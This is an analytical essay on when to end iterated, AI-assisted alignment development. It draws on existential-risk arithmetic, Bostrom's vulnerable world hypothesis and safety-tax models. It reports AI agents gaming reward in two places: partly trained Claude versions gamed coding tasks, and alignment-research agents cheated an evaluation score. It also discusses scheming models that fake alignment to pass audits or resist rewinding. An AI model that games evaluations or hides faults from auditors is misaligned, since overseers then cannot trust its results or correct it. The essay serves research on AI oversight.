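# When to stop: ending conditions for AI development that uses each generation of AI to make the next one safe

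## The process and the ways it could end

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. For current models, it is an engineering problem with imperfect solutions. Researchers have no broadly trusted method for aligning superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many of them consider failure to align it an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

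Several leading developers plan to close this gap with AI labour. They would align a model that does research about as well as a human expert, set many copies of it to work on alignment, and use the findings to align a somewhat stronger model. The stronger model would then do the research, and the cycle would repeat. This is the iterated process, also called alignment bootstrapping. Its appeal is that no step requires anyone to align a model vastly smarter than its overseer. Judging a research idea is also often easier than coming up with one, so people may be able to supervise researchers slightly more capable than they are. But the plan lacks a stopping condition, which is a stated test that, once met, ends the process or passes it to someone else.

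### One turn of the loop

*Putting up Bumpers*, a plan by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, describes how a developer would align one model. The developer takes a pretrained base model and fine-tunes it into a helpful and honest agent. During fine-tuning, auditors test the model with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal representations or prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant. These tests are the "bumpers", named after the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. When one of them shows a warning sign, the team looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes something and trains again. Anthropic did this on a small scale when partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 gamed their coding tasks, and adjusting the fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

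The team can leave this cycle in two ways. If the model is well aligned, as best anyone can tell, the team deploys it and keeps monitoring it. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the team changes plans and tries to explain why alignment looks intractable.

Both the testing and the rewinding depend on the model not working against them. A scheming AI pretends to be aligned in order to gain power or avoid correction later, so it would try to produce a clean audit. A corrigible AI accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people in charge, so it is easy to rewind. Rewinding may be impossible if the model resists or hides the faults that would have prompted it.

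Bowman also concedes that the tests become less reliable with repetition. Each pass discards models that fail the audits and keeps those that get through, which mildly selects for models that evade audits. Bowman thinks it plausible that a team with a full set of excellent and varied tests could run the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of passes could let a dangerous model through. The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence about whether the model that finally passes is safe, and a rule based only on the successful audit ignores it.

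Many published plans include a version of the larger loop, from one generation to the next. Google DeepMind describes its version under the heading of amplified oversight, and Anthropic under scalable oversight. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, an older plan, proposed training models to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to evaluate alone. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, have also written plans that include the loop.

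The critics' main complaint is that developers who rely on the loop are handing the hardest part to someone else. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Michael Dickens (2025) argues that these developers are admitting they cannot solve alignment themselves, and are betting on an untried technique to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. He seems right that the difficulty is unknown. That doesn't show the loop will fail, since the problem may turn out to be only moderately hard, but it does mean nobody can say in advance how many turns will be enough.

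The loop doesn't determine how much AI labour goes to safety, and a company that assigns a small share of its staff to alignment may well assign the same small share of its AIs. Even a constant share produces more safety research as the models improve, but whether that research keeps pace depends on how fast alignment gets harder compared with building more capable models.

### How far the loop has closed

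The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of AI research to AI. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which the work needs no human intervention. According to AISI, AI agents already write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

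*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives the fullest set of figures from inside an AI developer. In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Claude also improved on an exercise in speeding up the training code for a small AI model. It made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast on the same exercise in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

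Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose what to work on, and the results do not show parity with researchers. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In a control set of 127 moments where the researcher's own move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

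One experiment bears directly on the iterated process, because its subject was alignment itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future AI that outstrips them. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

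A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a vague starting hint, a shared forum and a server that returned scores, recovered 97% after five more days. Their work took a total of 800 agent hours and cost about $18,000.

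The result was weaker outside the original setting. The agents' best method scored 94% on mathematics tasks they had not worked on and 47% on coding tasks. Their second-best method scored 75% on mathematics and lowered performance on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes as within the noise. The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, without using the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They had chosen the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

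Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that the AIs doing the research can't game. This matters for stopping conditions because each one is an evaluation. The loop is making it easier to have and test ideas, but a stopping condition depends more on good evaluation design.

Later evidence shows a faster loop with people still in it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that measures what AI models can do. According to that summary, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from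 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

AI is less capable at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and reached 15% of the human method's gains. The two findings are compatible, because AI can double the speed of a research programme that people direct while still being poor at coming up with the programme's next big idea.

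### Why the loop has no natural end

Success in the Bumpers plan means that a model passes its audits and goes into use, and one of the stated uses is the company's own research and development. The model then helps build the next model that will need auditing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), describes a near future in which each version of Claude could come from the version before it with no human involvement, and nothing in that description marks any version as the last.

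The word "safe" doesn't define an ending condition either. Bowman deliberately leaves open how much confidence a developer should have before using a model, and argues only that testing and correcting is the quickest way to reach whatever level the developer picks. A company satisfied with 90% confidence and one that wants 99.9% could run the same audits on the same model and disagree about whether to continue. "Continue until it is safe enough" therefore needs a number or a test to define "enough".

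Bowman designed the plan for models at about the level of human experts, and expects two problems with systems well beyond that level. The cycle of testing and retraining may no longer finish, because existing methods stop working. If it does finish, that is weaker evidence of alignment, because a model with superhuman skill at reasoning about AI safety might evade the tests in ways no human tester would think of.

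Progress could stall by itself, for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas. Anthropic lists this as a possible future but thinks it unlikely. A stall would give people more time, but it isn't a stopping condition, because no one would have tested anything and development could resume soon after the shortage ended.

### Four endings

A permanent halt means that developers stop building more capable AI and never resume, though existing models can stay in use. For as long as the halt holds, it prevents both the danger and the benefits of the next generation. The difficulty is enforcement, which has to last for as long as the chips and the know-how to build more capable AI exist.

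A hold means deliberately staying at one capability level while AIs at that level do safety work. Human-expert level is the obvious candidate, because models at that level are good enough to do the research and people can still spot-check them. A hold needs conditions for both entering and leaving. It also uses up lead time, the period a project can devote to safety before a rival reaches the same capability.

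In a handoff, AIs take over nearly all safety research, strategy and building of successors. Development may well continue, but people no longer steer it or decide when to stop. Anthropic can imagine that once AI builds its own successors, the models might be wise enough to halt development if they can't solve alignment, or the occasional misalignment of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. People may be unable to take the work back, so they need grounds for trusting the AIs before they hand it over.

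The remaining possibility is to continue until no further gain in capability would bring a new danger. This requires getting through every dangerous level of capability on the way, and someone must be able to tell that the list of dangers is complete.

These endings can follow one another, as when a project holds for two years and then hands off. They are also hard to tell apart when the wording is loose. A "halt until AI is safe" that doesn't define "safe" could last a month or be permanent, depending on who interprets it.

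### The parts of a stopping rule

A usable rule has to specify what to measure, what value counts as the threshold, who judges whether a system has reached it, and what happens then. Anthropic similarly asks that any credible pause specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Anthropic's own policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

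Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. Capabilities grow from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast given the uncertainty. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so a speedup of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. A rule based on labour would therefore need a threshold near ten to trigger at the same time as this rule, which has a threshold of two.

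The choice of data matters as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold is 2, so the choice of data largely determines whether the threshold appears to have been met.

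It also matters who judges whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on the same policy and METR's findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had passed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

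Such a judgement usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its value depends on how closely it is scrutinised. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models automating research was "very low", and thought that the company's report did not adequately support it. Outside scrutiny is also limited. In the November assessment, Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

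A rule's consequence is easy to leave vague because it is the part that costs money. If research speed doubles, the rule could require a company to write another report, hold at its current level or stop altogether. The rule should also cover what happens while the judges disagree, since at the current pace a company may be able to build the next model during a few months of argument.

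## Setting the safety target: risk that is low and stays low

A developer's 99.9% confidence that a model is safe applies only to that model. A rule for ending the iterated process needs a safety target for the world the process leaves behind. One candidate is existential security, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020) as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The encyclopedia of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes it as a stable state of negligible existential risk.

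In Ord's account, humanity first reaches existential security, then goes through a long reflection to work out what is valuable, and finally sets about achieving its potential. Reaching security means preserving that potential by getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it by building safeguards that keep later dangers manageable. An aligned model that people can safely use next year helps preserve humanity's potential, but whether it also helps protect that potential depends on what people, or the AIs themselves, do with the model.

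### The arithmetic of staying safe

Ord thinks zero risk is impossible and instead treats risk as a budget that humanity has to stretch over its whole future. This is a much more demanding target than low risk in any one year, because small risks compound. With a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 centuries, it is less than 1 in 20,000.

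The outcome is very different if the risk keeps falling. Ord puts the risk for the current century at 1 in 6. If it started there and halved every century, the chance of surviving for all time would be 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 and so on, or about 70%. The first three centuries would account for 27 of the 30 percentage points lost.

A constant yearly risk can also be low enough, because the future has physical limits. The last stars will burn out in roughly 10^14 years. To keep total risk to 10% until then, the yearly risk h has to satisfy (1 − h)^(10^14) = 0.9, which gives about 10^−15.

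| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | Chance of surviving until the last stars burn out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 in 100 | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| Constant 1 in 1,000 | 37% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 6, halving every century | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 100, falling by a tenth every century | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 200, 1 in 300 and so on | 93% | 75% |
| Constant 1 in 10 trillion | over 99.99% | 90% |

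Even if risk keeps falling, it may fall too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), shows that survival for all time is possible only if cumulative risk, the area under the curve of the hazard rate, is finite. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, so the path that runs 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 300 eventually ends in catastrophe, though probably not until after the stars have burned out. Measuring the risk at a single moment doesn't show whether it is falling fast enough, so a stopping rule also needs evidence about the trend.

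### Risk from staying and risk from moving

The hazard rate combines state risks and transition risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, so it builds up for as long as the state lasts. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new state, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

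The main danger in the iterated process is that each time a developer trains a more capable generation, there is some chance that it turns out misaligned and uncontrollable. Total risk therefore depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. If the process has 20 generations to go and their risks are independent, keeping the total under 10% means keeping each one to about 0.5%. By the end of the process, that would use up nearly all of a 10% limit, leaving almost none for the rest of the future. The risks are probably not independent, since a flaw in one generation can carry over into the next.

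AI development adds state risk too. Once dangerous models exist, someone could steal or misuse them in any year, much as nuclear weapons have been a standing danger since their invention. AI development could also remove state risk, for example if aligned AI helps to detect new pathogens early or block misaligned systems. A halt or a hold prevents new transition risk while it lasts, but the cumulative risk from existing state risks keeps growing.

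Speed affects transition risk only if it changes how the individual risks combine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ. Leaving policy aside, if ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them in turn, so slower development is safer. If ζ is below 1, faster development is safer. People who want to slow AI down are in effect assuming that ζ is above 1 for AI. This seems plausible, because a developer in a hurry has less time to study one generation before building the next, but nobody has measured it.

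### What could bring the risk down

The most fully worked-out reason to expect a fall comes from economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In the 2024 model with Trammell, the level of technology, A, sets how much a society could consume. The society actually consumes a share x and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is then:

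constant × A^α × x^β

Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. Because β is larger than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further growth on safety can reduce the risk.

In this model, a poor society spends everything on consumption, and its risk rises as its technology advances. As the society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's wellbeing and a catastrophe would destroy more, so a planner gives up a growing share of its consumption for safety. Risk rises and then falls. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

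Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, their central estimate, doubling consumption makes each additional unit worth about 65% less. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and long-term survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-term survival, and if γ is below 1, the rate levels off. In their illustration, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. With the same inputs, the hazard rate falls by about 0.4% a year in the long run. Halving the risk at that pace would take about 170 years, but the danger could arrive within a few years.

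Permanent stagnation would not deliver existential security in this model, because if existing technology carries any risk, freezing it keeps the hazard rate above zero forever. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. But these results are mainly about technology as a whole. The 2024 paper includes an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety policy keeps to its old schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. The model is therefore a weak argument against a halt that covers only AI and lets vaccine research continue.

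Wealth does little to reduce risk if fear drives the spending. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, argued in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that a country afraid of conquest will pay for dangerous technology however much its citizens consume. The race to build AI looks similar. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if people fix the values of powerful AI before they notice the rising risk, the extra safety spending may never happen. A handoff made too early could have this effect.

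Defensive technology could lower the risk faster. In a comment quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Shulman argues that the risk could approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap, ubiquitous detection and sterilisation would protect people from engineered diseases, local production would help supply chains recover, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI. Settling other planets would limit the damage from any local disaster. A defence helps most if it exists before the weapon it counters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of developing protective technology first could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

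Institutions would have to deal with the competition that Shulman worries about. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* identifies three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure from deciding the world's future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their rivals. If none of them holds, a group that gives up capability for safety risks losing out to one that doesn't.

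### Whether the danger is temporary

These mechanisms all support the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk is unusually high now and will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. If it is true, most of the danger might end when the iterated process does. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how large and quick the drop would have to be.

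Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils. The chance of surviving them is 64% if they last two centuries, 11% if they last ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if they last fifty. Thorstad works out the value of an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 extra centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1%, it is worth 1.6 centuries, and if the perils last fifty centuries, it is worth only a tenth of a century. So the payoff is enormous only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is very low.

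Thorstad sees little reason to expect either. People who think the current risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Greater political unity would help, but the largest countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Merging every country into one would therefore raise the importance of human survival to its government by a factor of at most 20, far short of what the hypothesis needs. Space settlement mostly protects against natural disasters, whose risk Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

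Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth attributes the risk to consumption, when its main source is technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a mistake. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

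Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The model meets his first objection because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But it answers his asteroid example only by making β larger than α, which amounts to assuming that safety spending can outpace new dangers. They concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

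Another reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. On Thorstad's figures, cutting the current risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries if the perils lasted two centuries and the later risk were 1 in 10,000. With only a 10% chance that those conditions hold, the cut would still be worth 16 centuries in expectation. This is a good reason to aim for existential security, but it doesn't justify a rule that assumes the later safety.

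Thorstad sets aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that AI itself could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Many hopes for the iterated process depend on something like this, so the objections to the arguments from growth and space settlement leave open whether the perils will end.

### The vulnerable world

Better technology may never make the world safe by itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

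Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. That threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and still have existential security.

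Some vulnerabilities come from destruction becoming easy. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, one person would still struggle to devastate civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds would plausibly each destroy at least one city. Other vulnerabilities come from incentives. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. AI developers in a race face a similar choice, and if a stopping rule binds only one of them, the others still face it.

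Bostrom considers several ways to reduce the risk. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Building defences first gives people more time, but it isn't a lasting solution where attack keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. Changing people's motives does surprisingly little. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because for many such weapons the remaining half would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

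This leaves extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. Bostrom calculates that a state could continuously monitor everyone through wearable cameras and microphones for about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world GDP in total. Such a system could also help a tyrant stay in power forever, and a permanent dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. As a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses, Bostrom thinks the case for surveillance strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

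### Why one solution may not be enough

Advanced AI could remain a threat to civilization for as long as it exists. Even if one developer aligns its superintelligence perfectly, someone else could build a misaligned one the next year, or use an aligned one to do harm. Casper's *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* lists five conditions that whoever controls transformative AI has to keep meeting. The group has to keep out anyone who would cause havoc (exclusivity), try to bring about a good future (benevolence), avoid collapse and corruption (stability), keep its AI aligned (alignment), and be able to recover from disasters (resilience).

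Solving the technical alignment problem meets only one of the five conditions. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Judging by history, stability looks especially hard. Casper cites the Republic of Venice, which lasted 1,100 years, as the longest continuous government in history. Failing about once in 1,100 years is a yearly failure rate roughly a trillion times higher than the 10^−15 required if the risk is constant, although not every failure of government would be a catastrophe.

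Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Casper that this is a general governance problem and has little to do with AI in particular. If destruction keeps getting easier, the world needs some way to govern destructive technology. Solving alignment would then give the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and politics could change a great deal in that time. Casper answered that many of the available measures, such as auditing AI companies, are still specific to AI.

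AI might also make permanent management easier than history suggests. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, could protect their goals with digital error correction, and could return to an earlier version if those goals drifted. A regime built on such systems might far outlast Venice. But the same features would preserve a bad regime or a subtle mistake in its goals just as well, so handing over control requires stronger proof.

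If the perpetual-risk argument is right, no audit of a final model can establish existential security. The iterated process can still end, but someone has to keep managing the risk afterwards, and a stopping rule should specify who.

### What anyone could measure now

Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 10^−15. A clean record over n years rules out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 3/n. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years, which rules out only a yearly extinction risk above roughly 4%. Even that limit is generous, since no one would have been around to record a failure. The limit for natural hazards is much tighter because the record is far longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year.

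Forecasts can suggest that the current risk is too high. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe. But no forecaster has a track record that shows they can tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million billion.

Indirect measures are more practical. Casper's conditions can serve as a checklist, with something to track for each:

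| Condition | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Exclusivity | How many groups can build or steal the most dangerous models, and how soon others catch up |
| Benevolence | Whether courts or regulators can restrain the people who control the AI, and how often they do |
| Stability | Whether safety commitments survive changes of leadership and commercial losses |
| Alignment | How often outside reviewers overturn a developer's safety conclusions |
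| Resilience | How quickly authorities detect a new pathogen, or shut down a rogue AI system in a drill |

A bad result on any of the five would be strong evidence that the world hasn't reached existential security, but good results on all five wouldn't prove that the risk is negligible.

Spending on safety is another possible but ambiguous indicator. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of the true sacrifice, since it leaves out income lost to regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. A rising share of output spent on safety would be an early sign of the mechanism they describe, but it would not show that risk had started to fall. In their simplest model, risk falls soon after spending begins, but they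 consider this feature unappealing, and with a small change to the model, spending and risk can rise together for a time.

It may be more informative to measure the time between the appearance of each new dangerous capability and a working defence against it. For a model that can help design a pathogen, this gap would run from the day such a model first exists until screening and vaccines can contain the pathogens it could help design. If the gaps get shorter from one generation of AI to the next, and some defences start to arrive before the danger, that would be evidence of the downward trend in risk that existential security requires. If they get longer, the risk is probably rising, even if every model has passed its audit.

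## Whether the process must run until technology is complete

One candidate for the end of the iterated process is technological maturity, because the gap between a new danger and its defence would stop mattering if there were no new dangers left to invent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". This covers all technology, including medicine, manufacturing and weapons, and AI matters to it mainly because AI could do most of the inventing.

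Bostrom uses maturity to sort existential catastrophes into four classes:

| Class | Does humanity reach maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives but never gets there |
| Flawed realisation | Yes | It gets there in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | It gets there with good prospects and later ruins them |

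In the last two classes, technology is complete and the catastrophe happens anyway. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a world where machines replace people but have no consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy what they produce. That world would satisfy a stopping rule that tested only for technological maturity, and so would a permanent dictatorship with the same technology.

The stagnation class creates a problem for halts, because it makes a permanent halt to all technological progress an existential catastrophe by definition. The EA Forum essay *Existential risk is badly named* objects that this definition depends on ethical views that many people don't hold. Nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction, but how bad someone thinks it would be to never reach technological maturity depends on what kind of future they want.

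A permanent halt to AI alone might not count as stagnation. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says humanity could in principle get most, perhaps almost all, of the same abilities without advanced AI by writing separate software for each task, though he thinks AI is the much more realistic route. So stopping the iterated process could delay technological maturity by a very long time without ruling it out.

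### The argument for finishing

The main argument for continuing until technology is complete is that this ends transition risk, because once nobody can build anything more powerful, no invention can upset the balance between attack and defence. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes this view as assuming that a civilisation that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and that the danger comes from discovering them in a bad order.

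That assumption may be false. Bostrom allows that attack could keep its advantage even at maturity, which would make a bad balance permanent. State risk would also remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about frozen technology applies to mature technology too, because it has stopped changing and no later invention could make it safer. The risk must be negligible by the time invention ends, or institutions must reduce it afterwards.

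Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a society where human labour is obsolete and people struggle to find a purpose, but it assumes that they have already developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book likewise describes utopia as the result of humanity first dealing with the technological, moral and political challenges of AI. The book is therefore no evidence that technological maturity brings success.

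### Dangers on the way

A process that runs until technology is complete has to pass through every dangerous technology. Suppose there are 20 of them, and each carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives before its defence and no risk otherwise. If the order is random, each technology carries a 5% risk, and humanity has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through all 20. If planning puts the defence first nine times out of ten, the risk per technology drops to 1% and the chance of getting through all 20 rises to 82%.

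These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the end state is a poor guide to the risk of reaching it. Both civilisations end up with the same 20 weapons and 20 defences. A civilisation that left the order to chance but stopped after five pairs would have a 77% chance of surviving to that point.

The stretch from superintelligence to technological maturity could be much safer than the stretch before it. In the podcast, Bostrom says that if there is a black ball in the urn, it will most likely come from something that intermediate levels of AI make possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. AI that goes well could then protect against many other risks. If he is right, there is good reason to take great care during the intermediate stage but little reason to insist on reaching maturity.

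Developing technologies in a bad order can also do permanent damage without killing anyone. If one group gets decisive weapons before anyone else has defences, it can use each later invention to strengthen its position. By the time technology is complete, the group may have every tool that could keep it in power, and there will be no new inventions to help its opponents remove it.

Two points from *Deep Utopia* make this worse. Bostrom expects human nature to become entirely malleable at technological maturity, so a regime could change what its subjects want. Their contentment would be no evidence that the process had ended well. Bostrom also thinks that maturity leaves some coordination problems unsolved. In an essay quoted by Smith, a blogger at the Times of Israel, Bostrom warns that even rapid space settlement couldn't keep up with unrestricted population growth among uploads, which are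 minds running on computers. Smith also quotes a passage suggesting that some of the coordination may have to happen before further progress makes it too difficult. If the technology is finished before the politics is settled, it could be too late for that coordination.

### How the cost of safety changes

Keeping a technology safe can get harder and then easier as the technology improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* models this with a safety tax, the amount spent on safety as a share of the amount spent on capabilities. A 10% tax means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on making the technology more powerful.

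Some safety problems have a lasting solution. For example, builders who use fire-resistant materials can put up much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems, like computer security, need new work whenever the underlying technology changes. Many are a mixture, with one big problem to solve and a smaller amount of work that continues forever.

Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because weak technology does little harm, and then to rise to a peak. Near the peak, the tax includes the work of discovering safety methods as well as using them. Once technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about capabilities or safety, so the tax covers only the use of known methods and stays constant. This final level could be low, but the argument doesn't prove that it will be. The tax could also have several peaks, or never rise above its final level if researchers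 finish the safety work early.

Here is an invented example, with all spending in the same units and added up from the start:

| Stage | Spent on capabilities | Safety spending required | Required tax | Safety spending at a steady 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 2 |
| Middle | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| Late | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 200 |
| Mature | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 2,000 |

A developer who always puts 20% into safety is safe at the start and has a surplus at maturity, but falls 60 units short in the middle. The surplus doesn't help if the catastrophe has already happened. To get through the middle stage safely, the developer could pause at the early stage, put 60 extra units into safety, and then continue at 20%.

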